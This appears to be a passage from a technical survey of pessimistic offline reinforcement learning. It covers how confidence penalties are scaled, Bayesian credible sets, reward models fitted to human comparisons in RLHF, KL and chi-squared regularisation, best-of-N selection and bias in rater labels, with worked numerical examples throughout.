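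The constants of Li and colleagues are not usable either. The sample size in their theorem for the discounted setting includes a factor of 21,000c, or about three million, and their theorem for the episodic setting does not cover the much narrower penalty they used in the gambler's problem. The shape of the penalty carries over from the proofs to practice, shrinking with the square root of the count and growing with the variance, but its scale has to be chosen another way.

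### How practitioners set the width

In practice the scale is usually a free multiplier. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a survey, gives the common form as

Q̂(s,a) − λU(s,a),

where U is some measure of uncertainty and λ controls the pessimism. If U were 1/√N(a) in a bandit with two arms, λ would be L′, and each λ would imply a δ of 4 exp(−2λ²). That is 54% at λ = 1 and 0.000006% at λ = 3. At λ = 0.5 it is 243%, so a modest search over λ soon leaves the range where a confidence level means anything.

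Buckman and colleagues study a multiplier α that runs from 0, the greedy method, to 1, the full confidence interval. If u(π) is the half-width of the interval for the value of policy π, they bound the regret by

min over π of [ gap(π) + (1 + α) u(π) ] + (1 − α) × max over π of u(π).

In the earlier example with 1,000 records of one arm and 4 of the other, if the first arm is best, the bound is 0.787 at α = 0, 0.44 at α = 0.5 and 0.094 at α = 1. The bound never rises with α, because no policy's uncertainty exceeds the maximum, so α = 1 always minimises it. Buckman and colleagues write that the best α generally lies between the extremes. That may well be true of actual performance, but it does not follow from the bound.

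In their own experiments, they rescaled α to absorb all the constants, so α = 1 no longer means a full confidence interval. They chose α by a small manual search, which gave 1 in a gridworld of 64 squares and 0.25 in four simplified Atari games. They had no counts for the games, so they penalised the distance between the learned policy and the recorded one. This penalty does not shrink as data accumulate, so the method may fall short of the best policy even with unlimited data. Without the rescaling, the penalty would also be far too large. At the gridworld's discount factor of 0.99, any α of 0.01 or more would make the method copy the recorded policy.

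Methods that use neural networks need a substitute for counts, and in the early 2020s many used ensembles. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) trained n value networks and used the lowest of their estimates. This is much like taking the mean of the estimates and subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation that grows with n. If the estimates were independent normal draws, the multiple would be 0.56 for two networks, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Ensemble size therefore affects the width of the penalty only weakly, much as δ does. But the standard deviation measures how much networks trained on the same data disagree, which may differ from the sampling error. Buckman and colleagues consider ensemble penalties poorly motivated in theory for this purpose.

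Two other papers from that period studied the width directly. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu et al., 2022) searched over the penalty together with settings such as the number of models and the length of simulated episodes. The best combinations differed greatly from the hand-tuned ones in use and performed much better. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline RL* (Hong et al., 2022) made the confidence level an input to the value function, so that one network learned lower bounds for many levels. The policy could then adjust its level during deployment based on what it observed, which a purely offline learner cannot do.

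Recent methods still set the multiplier by hand. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixes its pessimism coefficient at 1 in every test environment. It also limits how far a cautious auxiliary policy may depart from the learned one, using a second setting that shrinks from 1 to 0 over training on the grounds that later training needs less pessimism.

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) adapts the penalty to the data. It measures how isolated each recorded state and action is by its average distance to its nearest neighbours. Distances below a chosen quantile incur no penalty. Above it, the method multiplies the excess by

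λ_base × (2 − 1.5ρ),

where ρ is the local density of the data, and subtracts the result from the recorded reward before ordinary training begins. If ρ runs from 0 to 1, a record in the sparsest region gets four times the multiplier of one in the densest. This brings back the dependence on data that a constant coefficient lacks, but someone still has to choose λ_base and the quantile, and neither is a probability of error.

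There may be no single best penalty width. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on four datasets from two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. It selected one optimistic and one pessimistic policy from those trained on each dataset, then compared them on the original task and a new one. Which policy was preferable depended on the later task, so offline training alone could not have determined the choice. These policies were starting points for further online learning, so the result is weaker evidence about policies that stay fixed after offline training.

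### Choosing a width without online trials

Buckman and colleagues object to choosing a multiplier by training a policy for each value and running them all, because this gathers new information from the environment, which the offline setting forbids. Researchers have often done it anyway. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews work on tuning with online evaluations that papers do not report. In one such study, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov showed that each algorithm's measured performance changes with the number of evaluations it gets. A benchmark score may therefore reflect a multiplier that a hospital could not have found, because it can't try out twenty policies on its patients.

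The alternative is to rank the candidates using the dataset alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) did this for policies that decide how long buses should wait at stops to stay evenly spaced. It trained them with different settings on historical data and ranked them by the average value that each policy's critic (its value network) assigned in the last round of training.

That statistic may work for some settings, but it cannot be used to choose a penalty width. On a fixed dataset, the highest penalised score never rises as the penalty widens. In the example with 1,000 and 4 records, it falls from 0.75 with no penalty to 0.553 with the LCB penalty. Ranking widths by critic value would therefore always favour no penalty, which allows the overestimation that pessimism is meant to prevent.

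Ranking policies by a valid lower bound on their value avoids this problem. If the analyst gives each of m methods a failure probability of δ/m, all of their lower bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the highest bound is still valid after it is selected. The analyst can use this ranking to choose between, say, a Hoeffding and a Bernstein penalty, but not to choose δ, because a larger δ always produces a higher bound.

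Setting records aside for testing helps only with options that the data cover. If the clinic held back two of its four records of the rare treatment, the Hoeffding half-width for the test would be 1.05, wider than the whole range of the reward. Choosing a width from held-out data is also a small offline decision problem, with the candidate policies as its arms. It is easier than the original problem when there are ten candidates instead of millions, but the analyst still needs a rule for candidates with few relevant records.

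More elaborate methods estimate each policy's value from data that another policy collected. These off-policy estimators also have settings, which *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out researchers tuned online as well. The paper presents TOReL, a tuning method that uses only offline data, and reports that the settings it picked gave high online returns across different algorithms and datasets. An online bandit algorithm needed a lot of interaction to identify comparable settings reliably. These results suggest that the penalty's width can be chosen from offline data, though good average performance on benchmarks doesn't guarantee a good choice for a particular hospital's records.

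### Credible sets and percentiles

A Bayesian analyst can derive the width from a posterior distribution. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), which concerns rules for adapting treatment to the patient, constructs a credible set that contains the model's parameters with posterior probability of at least 1 − α. It then scores each treatment by a lower bound over that set. The paper presents this as a way to avoid tuning the degree of pessimism. The user still chooses the level 1 − α, but by convention, usually 0.9 or 0.95, rather than by trial. As the data grow, the lower bounds also become valid in the frequentist sense.

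The two-arm example illustrates such a penalty. If rewards are successes or failures and every success rate is equally likely beforehand, the posterior puts 95% probability on a success rate above 0.574 for the arm with 1,000 records and above 0.343 for the arm with 4. The Hoeffding bounds were 0.553 and 0.010. Both methods pick the first arm, but with records averaging 0.75, the credible bound would switch to the second arm somewhere between 20 and 24 records, while the LCB rule would need 57.

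Most of the difference for the rare arm comes from Hoeffding's inequality and the allowance for two arms and two-sided errors. An exact binomial bound for that arm alone, at the same one-sided 95% level and with no prior, is 0.249 rather than 0.010. The prior accounts for the rest of the difference.

In an MDP, the same credible level can lead to very different penalties depending on which quantity has to lie in the set. A credible region for the transition probabilities has to contain the whole vector of next-state probabilities. A pessimistic backup needs less than that, only a lower percentile of one number, the expected next value. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares credible regions with smaller sets that it builds from such percentiles, known as value-at-risk sets. With plenty of data and S possible next states, it proves that a credible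 region does not fit inside the value-at-risk set even after enlarging that set by any factor below

√( χ²(S − 1, 1 − α) ) / Φ⁻¹(1 − α),

where the numerator uses a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom and the denominator a quantile of the normal distribution. At the 95% level the factor is 1.2 for 2 next states, 2.5 for 10 and 6.7 for 100. "95% pessimistic" is therefore an incomplete description of a method.

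The chance that the set misses the truth can also matter much more than it does in a bandit. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) starts from a posterior over transition models and shifts weight towards those that give the policy a low value. Its theorem limits the average amount by which the resulting estimate exceeds the policy's true value. Part of the limit depends on the method's own settings, and the rest is

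2δγ² R_max d_max / (1 − γ)³.

Here δ is the chance that the true model is outside the set of candidates, R_max is the largest reward, and d_max, which is at most 1, measures how far outside the set the true model can be. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = d_max = 1, this comes to 1,620δ. No value can exceed 10, so the guarantee is empty unless δ is below about 0.6%. With γ = 0.99, δ has to be below 0.005%. Making δ small widens a penalty only slightly, but here δ has to be small enough to offset the cube of the effective horizon.

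A learner with a posterior can also do without a penalty. Uehara and Sun analyse a method that repeatedly draws a model from the posterior and improves the policy a little under that model. The sampled models agree where data are plentiful, so the improvements add up, but they can be wrong where data are scarce, and the algorithm does nothing to steer the policy away from those regions. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it limits the average loss over problems drawn from the prior, not the loss on the worst of them.

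*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) ties the width to a safety requirement instead. Its idealised agent ranks possible models of the world by posterior probability, keeps the most probable ones until their total probability reaches a set level, and maximises its worst-case reward over those. It can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human. Cohen and Hutter prove that, given an assumption about which models the agent considers, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability at least 1 − δ, never cause an event that has not happened before. Over time, the agent defers to the mentor less, and the value of its policy becomes at least as high as the mentor's. The proof depends on the agent being able to ask the mentor when its models disagree, which a learner with only a fixed dataset cannot do.

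## Rewards learned from human comparisons

The methods so far learn from numerical rewards, which people often cannot supply. A judge may find it hard to score essays on a consistent scale but easy to say which of two is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, uses such comparisons. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, developers fit a reward model to their choices, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. When the comparisons are fixed in advance, this is an offline problem with prompts as states and responses as actions. As in other offline problems, the learner may favour a response whose reward it has overestimated from very little data.

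### Fitting rewards to choices

The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ) = σ( r(B) − r(A) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Judges choose B half the time if the rewards are equal, 73% of the time if B's reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. The maximum-likelihood rewards are those that make the observed choices most probable. If judges preferred B in 58 of 100 comparisons, the fitted reward difference is log(58/42) = 0.32, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.72.

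With many prompts and responses, the fit has to share information between them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is θ*ᵀφ(s,a), where φ is a known vector of d features and θ* is unknown. In a language model, the features can come from a pre-trained network with its last layer removed. Each comparison contributes the difference x between the features of its two responses. Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the N comparisons, and write ‖v‖_M for √(vᵀMv). With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted θ̂ satisfies

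‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ c √( κ²(d + log(1/δ))/N + λB² ),

where B is the largest allowed length of θ, λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible, and c is a constant that the theorem does not specify. All θ that satisfy this inequality in place of θ* form the confidence set.

The factor κ is 2 + exp(D) + exp(−D), where D is the largest possible difference between two rewards. Raising D from 1 to 4 increases κ from about 5 to 57, which makes the confidence set 11 times wider. Shrinking it back to its original width requires about 124 times as many comparisons. When one response is far better than another, judges nearly always choose it, so their choices provide little information about the size of the gap.

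The confidence level matters even less here than in a bandit. With 1,000 features, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.000001 widens the set by about half a percent. The width formally comes from a confidence level, but it depends almost entirely on the number of features, κ and the unspecified c.

Judges can also rank several responses at once. To train InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, OpenAI split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that this works, but fitting each ranking as a whole gives more precise estimates once there are enough data.

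### Pessimism relative to a reference

Comparisons give information only about differences in reward. Adding 10 to every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can give a lower bound on the reward of a single response. A pessimistic rule therefore needs a reference response and has to bound how much worse than the reference each response might be.

In the example with 58 preferences out of 100, if A is the reference, A scores exactly 0 and B scores −0.07, the lower end of the interval for r(B) − r(A), so the pessimistic rule picks A. If B is the reference, B scores 0 and A scores −0.72, so the rule picks B, even though the data and the confidence level are the same. The rule keeps whichever response is the reference if the interval includes zero.

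Zhu and colleagues give a similar example with features. Responses A and B have features (1, 0) and (1, 1), so their difference is (0, 1) and the data provide no information about the first feature. If λ = 0.0001, the uncertainty factor that multiplies the width of the confidence set is 100 for either response. Subtracting A's features from both reduces it to 0 for A and about 1 for B.

Their remark that subtracting a constant vector from the features does not change the resulting policy is true of the greedy policy but not of the pessimistic one, as the example with 58 preferences shows. Their rule of thumb is to subtract the most common feature vector in the data, which favours common responses when the evidence is weak.

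### The pessimistic estimator and where greed fails

For a policy π, let m(π) be the average feature vector of its responses, and let v be the reference vector. The pessimistic estimator of Zhu and colleagues solves

max over policies π of min over θ in the confidence set of θᵀ( m(π) − v ).

Ignoring the limit on the length of θ, the inner minimum has a closed form:

θ̂ᵀ( m(π) − v ) − f × √( (m(π) − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (m(π) − v) ),

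where f is the width of the set. The first term is the policy's estimated advantage over the reference, and the second is its penalty. By the same three steps as in the bandit proof, the loss relative to the best policy π* is at most twice the penalty of π*. For a fixed λ the term λB² does not vanish as N grows, but λ can shrink like 1/N or, if Σ is invertible, be zero. The bound is then of order

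κ √( (d + log(1/δ))/N ) × √( (m(π*) − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (m(π*) − v) ).

The last factor measures coverage. It is small when the comparisons vary in the direction that separates the best policy from the reference, even if no comparison includes the best policy's responses.

Zhu and colleagues use this property to construct a problem where the greedy policy fails. The problem has one prompt with four responses, and θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

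| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2. The remaining one is between responses 2 and 3, and response 2 wins with probability 27% even though it is worse. If response 2 wins, the fit gives the first feature a positive weight, so responses 1 and 2 appear better than 3 and 4. The greedy rule then loses at least 1. Further comparisons of 1 and 2 cannot correct the mistake, because the two responses share the first feature. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected loss is always at least 0.1, and they give a proof for N above 500.

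The best response, response 4, never appears in a comparison. But it differs from response 3 only in the second feature, which the many comparisons of responses 1 and 2 measure well. With response 3 as the reference, the penalty for response 4 shrinks as 1/√N, while the penalties for responses 1 and 2 do not shrink. The pessimistic estimator's loss therefore goes to zero.

They also prove that, among problems whose coverage factor (with v = 0) is at most Λ, no rule can have a worst-case loss below the order of Λ√(d/N), provided N and Λ are large enough. The pessimistic estimator matches this lower bound up to a constant when the range of rewards is fixed. The bound does not contain κ, so it leaves open how much of the widening for large reward differences is necessary.

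### Comparing whole trajectories

In longer tasks, judges may compare two complete trajectories, such as two conversations or two courses of treatment. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the pessimistic approach to general classes of reward functions. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within

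ζ = c log(M/δ)

of the highest, where M measures the size of the class. It then picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference distribution of trajectories. The threshold comes from a confidence level, again up to an unspecified constant.

The loss relative to any target policy is at most of order C_r κ √(log(M/δ)/N), where C_r measures the error in the reward difference between target and reference relative to the typical error on the compared pairs. If the target is the reference, C_r is zero, so with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy is no worse than the reference. Zhan and colleagues recommend using one of the two distributions that generated the data as the reference, so that this guarantee compares the learned policy with the recorded behaviour.

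In general, C_r² can be as large as the maximum ratio of a whole trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability under the data. This ratio can far exceed the step-by-step coverage coefficient. In the earlier coin-tossing example, the ratio was about a million and the coefficient was 2. Zhan and colleagues prove that step-by-step coverage is not enough in their setting, because any learner can incur a constant loss no matter how many comparisons it has.

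Comparisons can fail to identify the best trajectory even when the data cover every action at every step. Consider a two-step problem in which each step offers action 0 or 1, and the data contain only the trajectories (0, 1) and (1, 0), in equal numbers. Each action then appears half the time at each step. Suppose one action is better than the other by the same amount at both steps, but the learner does not know which. The two trajectories have equal total rewards either way, so the learner cannot determine from comparing them whether (1, 1) or (0, 0) is best.

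Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that step-by-step coverage is enough under a different assumption about the data. In their setting, one policy generates both trajectories in each pair and chooses each action from the current state alone. In the example, such a policy would also produce (0, 0) and (1, 1). Their algorithm, OPAC, fits rewards and values together and has a loss of order

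H² √( C*/N ),

multiplied by constants that depend on the comparison model. These constants could be large for long episodes, because judges' choices become nearly certain when total rewards are far apart.

When each trajectory instead has a numerical score for its total reward, Ren and Xie prove that this rate is the best possible up to logarithms. It corresponds to H⁴C*/ε² trajectories, compared with a lower bound of order H³/ε² when the data include a reward at every step. Learning from totals alone can therefore take H times as many trajectories, or 20 times as many for a 20-step episode. Far more are needed if the goal is for every step to succeed and the data record only whether all of them did. Guaranteeing an expected loss below 1/8 over 20 steps then takes at least 262,144 trajectories, even with deterministic transitions and a coverage coefficient of at most 2.

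OPAC, much like PSPI, adds the errors in fitting rewards and values to its objective with a fixed weight instead of using a confidence threshold. The theorem shows that a suitable weight exists, but in practice the user would have to tune it. FREEHAND's exact search is computationally hard, and Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing its threshold with a similar weighted term. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops another algorithm and assumes that the data cover the best policy's whole trajectories.

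Judges can also compare single actions by their long-run value. For this case, Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for a greedy rule with no penalty. The data need to cover the states that the best policy visits, and one of the two compared actions has to range over all available actions. Near-ties between the best action and another must also be rare. These conditions resemble those for the greedy version of soft Q-learning.

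### What a KL penalty does

A confidence set is difficult to compute when the reward model is a neural network. RLHF systems usually penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, typically the language model before this stage of training. The objective for each prompt is

E_π[ r(a) ] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ) ],

and, as in soft Q-learning with temperature 1/η, the policy that maximises it is

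π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp( η r(a) ).

A small η means a strong penalty. Zhu and colleagues present their analysis as a theoretical reason for such a penalty, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. But this penalty differs from a confidence penalty in two ways.

First, the KL penalty does not depend on the amount of data. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in 1,000 times. At η = 10, the penalty for always giving that response is 0.69, whether the dataset contains 10 records of it or 1,000. With the same increase in records, the Hoeffding penalty for two arms at δ = 0.05 falls from 0.47 to 0.047.

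Second, the KL penalty grows only logarithmically as a response becomes rarer, while the error in its estimated reward can grow like the square root of its rarity. Suppose A and B each make up almost half of the reference policy's responses and have estimated rewards of 0.5 and 0.4. A third response, R, appears once in 10,000 and is worthless, but its only record shows a reward of 1. At η = 10, the regularised policy gives A 72%, B 26% and R 2% of the time. Making A nine times as likely as B requires an η of about 22, at which R makes up 91.5% of responses. No value of η favours A over B this strongly while keeping R rare.

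### Whether KL removes the need for a confidence penalty

Several recent papers prove that a learner can do well with a KL penalty and no confidence penalty. They measure loss on the regularised objective, so departing from the reference counts as a real cost. If the reward model's error is small, the loss is approximately

(η/2) × the variance of that error over the policy's responses.

Halving the error in the learned reward therefore quarters the loss. With N records, the squared error falls like 1/N, so reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of 1/ε records, compared with 1/ε² for the unregularised problem. A constant error in the reward does not affect the variance, which is useful because comparisons cannot detect such an error.

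Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, start from the fact that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the best regularised policy always stays within a factor of exp(η) of the reference. Data that cover the reference therefore cover every policy that could be best. Their method fits a Bradley–Terry reward model and uses it directly in the formula for π. It achieves a loss of at most ε with

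N ≥ 6η exp(2η + 1) × C log(M/δ) / ε

comparisons, where M is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy, and is 1 if both responses in every pair come from it. The first factor is about 120 at η = 1, 1.8 million at η = 5 and 79 billion at η = 10. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the penalty is strong.

A confidence penalty can reduce this dependence. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* studies an algorithm that uses numerical rewards and subtracts

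b(s,a) = √( 4 log(2SA/δ) / N(s,a) )

from each average before exponentiating, where S is the number of contexts and A the number of arms. Here η belongs to the objective and δ is a confidence level. In the earlier example with 1,000 records of one arm and 4 of another, the KL penalty alone gave the rare arm 88% of the probability at η = 50. Subtracting b at δ = 0.05 brings that share practically to zero.

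The algorithm's loss is of order ηSAC*/N when η is below about √(N/(SAC*)), and of order √(SAC*/N) when it is above. Matching lower bounds show that no algorithm can improve either rate by more than logarithmic factors. With one context, ten arms, C* = 4 and 10,000 records, the rate changes at η of about 16. Here C* is defined for the best regularised policy and is at most exp(η). The loss can therefore still include a factor exponential in η, but only if the data cover that policy very poorly.

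The number of arms appears in these rates, although the ordinary bandit rate depends on it only logarithmically. This happens because a KL penalty spreads the best policy over all equally good arms. Suppose three of nine arms are tied for best and the reference policy is uniform. An ordinary best policy can choose just one of them, which gives C* = 9, but the regularised one gives all three equal probability, so its C* is at most 3. Problem classes with the same C* are therefore not equally hard under the two objectives.

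*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) finds the same pattern in sequential problems. Its first algorithm uses no explicit pessimism and needs on the order of 1/ε records. A pessimistic version keeps that rate and removes an explicit exponential dependence on the regularisation parameter and the horizon.

*Beyond Pessimism* (2026) avoids the exponential factor without a confidence penalty in two-player zero-sum games. It requires a stronger coverage assumption, that the data cover play in which one player follows the equilibrium policy and the other follows any policy.

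*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reverses the arguments of the divergence and penalises KL(π_ref‖π). This discourages the policy from dropping responses that the reference gives, but doesn't stop it from adding responses that the reference never gives. The learner therefore has to exclude those separately, and it also subtracts the same δ-based penalty b. The table omits constants and logarithms.

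| Result | Confidence penalty | Records for a loss of ε | What the data must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | None | η exp(2η) C/ε | The reference policy |
| *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, strong penalty | Set by δ | ηSAC*/ε | The best regularised policy |
| Zhao and colleagues | Set by δ | ηSA(C*)²/ε | The best regularised policy |
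| *Beyond Pessimism* | None | (η + η³)C/ε | Any deviation by one player from equilibrium |

When transitions are random, the ratio between the best regularised policy and the reference policy can be unbounded. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) shows that data from the reference policy can still be enough over a range of temperatures, the parameter that scales the KL term. It leaves open whether pessimism is necessary at large temperatures.

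These fast rates apply only if staying close to the reference is part of the goal. Suppose that a developer cares about reward alone and uses KL just as a safeguard. If a policy never gives a response more than C times as often as the reference does, the learned policy's reward is lower than that policy's by at most

ε + log(C)/η.

For C = 4, keeping the second term at 0.1 requires η of about 14, which makes the factor exp(2η) in the greedy guarantee about 10¹². With the confidence penalty, the sample requirement is ηSAC*/ε. Since η has to grow like 1/ε, this is again of order 1/ε². KL regularisation therefore gives no faster rate for this purpose, and the known guarantees are far better with a confidence penalty than without one.

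Wu and colleagues simulated online learning with six actions and η = 1, and compared the greedy method with optimistic ones. The methods learned at similar speeds, but the greedy one had slightly more regret. These experiments do not settle the question for offline learning. At η = 1, no candidate policy can give a response more than 2.7 times as often as the reference policy does, so a greedy learner has little room to exploit errors in the rewards.

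### A penalty that grows with the uncertainty

Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows much faster than KL as a policy moves towards rare responses. Define

C(π) = E_π[ π(a)/π_ref(a) ].

The χ² divergence between π and π_ref is C(π) − 1. For a policy that always gives response R in the example above, C(π) is 10,000, while the KL divergence is 9.2.

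To see why this is the right quantity, let u be the root-mean-square error of the reward model over the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model overestimates any policy π by at most u√C(π). For any positive β,

u √C(π) ≤ (β/2) C(π) + u²/(2β).

Subtracting (β/2)C(π) from a policy's estimated reward therefore removes any possible overestimate, apart from a constant that is the same for all policies and cannot affect their ranking. The policy that maximises the penalised estimate loses at most

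u √C(π*) + (β/2) C(π*) + u²/(2β)

relative to the best policy π*. At β = u/√C(π*), this equals 2u√C(π*), which depends on the coverage of the best policy alone. With comparisons, a constant error cancels, so u can be the standard deviation of the error.

The maximising policy has a simple form:

π(a) = π_ref(a) × max( 0, (r̂(a) − c)/β ), with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

A response's probability now grows linearly with its estimated reward instead of exponentially. In the three-response example, β = 0.063 makes A nine times as likely as B, as η = 22 did under KL, but R gets only 0.1% of the probability, compared with 91.5% under KL.

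Huang and colleagues apply this idea without a separate reward model, by modifying direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO starts from the formula for the best KL-regularised policy, which implies that

r(a) = (1/η) log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ) + a constant.

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the constant and gives the probability of each choice in terms of the policy itself, so DPO can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The new algorithm, χPO, makes the same substitution with

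r(a) = β ( z + log z ) + a constant, where z = π(a)/π_ref(a).

This corresponds to a penalty that combines χ² and KL. The logarithm keeps every probability positive, and the extra z increases the estimated reward needed for large departures from the reference probabilities. Raising a response from 10 to 20 times its reference probability takes an additional estimated reward of 10.7β, compared with 0.69β with the logarithm alone.

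With a suitable β, χPO's loss is of order √(C(π*) log(|Π|/δ)/N) for a class Π of candidate policies, times a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. β should shrink like 1/√N, so the penalty weakens as data accumulate, unlike a fixed KL term. The suitable β also depends on C(π*), which the developer does not know, and it depends on the confidence level only through a logarithm. In practice, β is a tuning parameter.

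### Choosing among sampled responses

A developer can also use a reward model without further training. Best-of-N selection draws m responses from the reference policy (N already stands for the number of comparisons) and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. This makes any response at most m times as likely as under the reference policy, so C(π) ≤ m and the reward model overestimates the result by at most u√m. Choosing a small m is therefore a form of pessimism, because it limits this overestimate.

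In the three-response example, the procedure returns A 99.8% of the time and R 0.1% of the time when it draws 10 responses. With 10,000 draws, R appears at least once with probability 63%, and the procedure returns it whenever it appears.

The best m balances this danger against the chance of missing good responses. Suppose that π* never gives a response more than M times as often as the reference does, and that estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1. The loss relative to π* is then at most

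u√M + u√m + exp(−m/M).

The last term bounds the chance that the m draws fail to provide a usable sample from π*. With M = 10 and u = 0.02, the full bound is 0.49 for m = 10, 0.21 for m = 50 and 0.70 for m = 1,000. If only the average ratio C(π*) is bounded, a similar argument gives a loss of order (C(π*)u²)^{1/3} at the best m, ignoring logarithms. When u is small, this is worse than the u√C(π*) that a χ² penalty achieves.

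A second paper by Huang and colleagues, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), applies the χ² penalty to this setting. Their algorithm scores the m responses, finds the c for which the average of max(0, (r̂ − c)/β) is 1, and uses rejection sampling to return a response with probability proportional to max(0, r̂ − c). Drawing more responses brings the result closer to the χ²-regularised policy instead of making the selection more extreme. In the example, R's share stays near 0.1% however large m is.

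Here too, β sets the degree of pessimism, and its ideal value is u/√C(π*). More comparisons reduce the part of u that comes from sampling error, and that part can be bounded at a chosen confidence level. But u also includes any systematic error in the reward model, so a β calculated from the number of comparisons alone can be too small.

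## Errors in a learned reward that more data does not remove

Every guarantee so far assumes that the intervals contain the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality supports this assumption only if the recorded rewards equal the true reward on average. When the rewards are human judgements, or the output of a model fitted to them, their average can differ systematically from the true reward, and collecting more labels does not reduce that error.

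*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes one source of such errors, the rater's state, which can shift judgements in a consistent direction on certain kinds of prompt. Raters who work under the same conditions can share the shift, and a reward model fitted to their choices then learns it as if it were a preference. The paper cites evidence from supervised learning that larger datasets alone do not reliably stop a model from amplifying a bias.

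### When more labels make the choice worse

Suppose option A is truly worth 0.6 and has 1,000 accurate labels, each 0 or 1. Option B is worth 0.5, but raters like something irrelevant about it, so its labels average 0.7. With two options and δ = 0.05, the LCB rule subtracts 1.48/√N(a) from each average. If A's labels average 0.6, its lower bound is 0.553. B's lower bound exceeds 0.553 once B has at least 102 labels.

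| Labels of B | Interval for B | Chance that the rule picks B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 to 1.00 | 5% |
| 102 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 50% |
| 400 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.65 to 0.75 | above 99.99% |

The intervals in the table use the expected label average, and the chances use a normal approximation. B's interval stops containing the true value of 0.5 at 55 labels. Between 55 and 101 labels, the premise of the proof is false, but the rule is still more likely to choose A. This is because the penalty on B happens to outweigh the bias. The greedy rule would be more likely to choose B from the first label. Pessimism therefore delays the mistake here, but adding more data eventually causes it.

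The guarantee limits the loss to 2 × 0.047 = 0.094, twice the penalty of A, but the rule loses 0.1. With more labels of both options, this bound would go to zero while the actual loss stayed at 0.1. A stricter confidence level hardly helps. With 400 labels of B, δ would have to be below 8 × 10⁻²⁶ before the rule chose A. With 1,000, no δ would make it choose A, because the two penalties are equal.

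The direction of the bias also matters. If raters had underrated B, the rule would have picked A even more reliably. Systematic error does harm when raters overrate a bad option or underrate all the good ones.

### Adding an allowance for bias

An analyst who knows a limit on the bias can add it to the penalty. Let w(a) be the most by which the labels of option a can be wrong on average. If the ordinary intervals hold for the labels' own means, then

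|r̂(a) − r(a)| ≤ b(a) + w(a) for every option a.

The new rule picks the option with the largest r̂(a) − b(a) − w(a). The three steps of the bandit proof go through as before:

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) − w(â) ≥ r̂(a) − b(a) − w(a) ≥ r(a) − 2b(a) − 2w(a).

The loss is therefore at most

min over a of [ Δ(a) + 2b(a) + 2w(a) ], with probability at least 1 − δ.

More data shrinks b(a) but does not change w(a). In the example, suppose the analyst knows that A's labels are accurate and that B's may be off by 0.2. B's score is about 0.5 − b(B), which stays below 0.553 for any number of labels, so the rule keeps choosing A.

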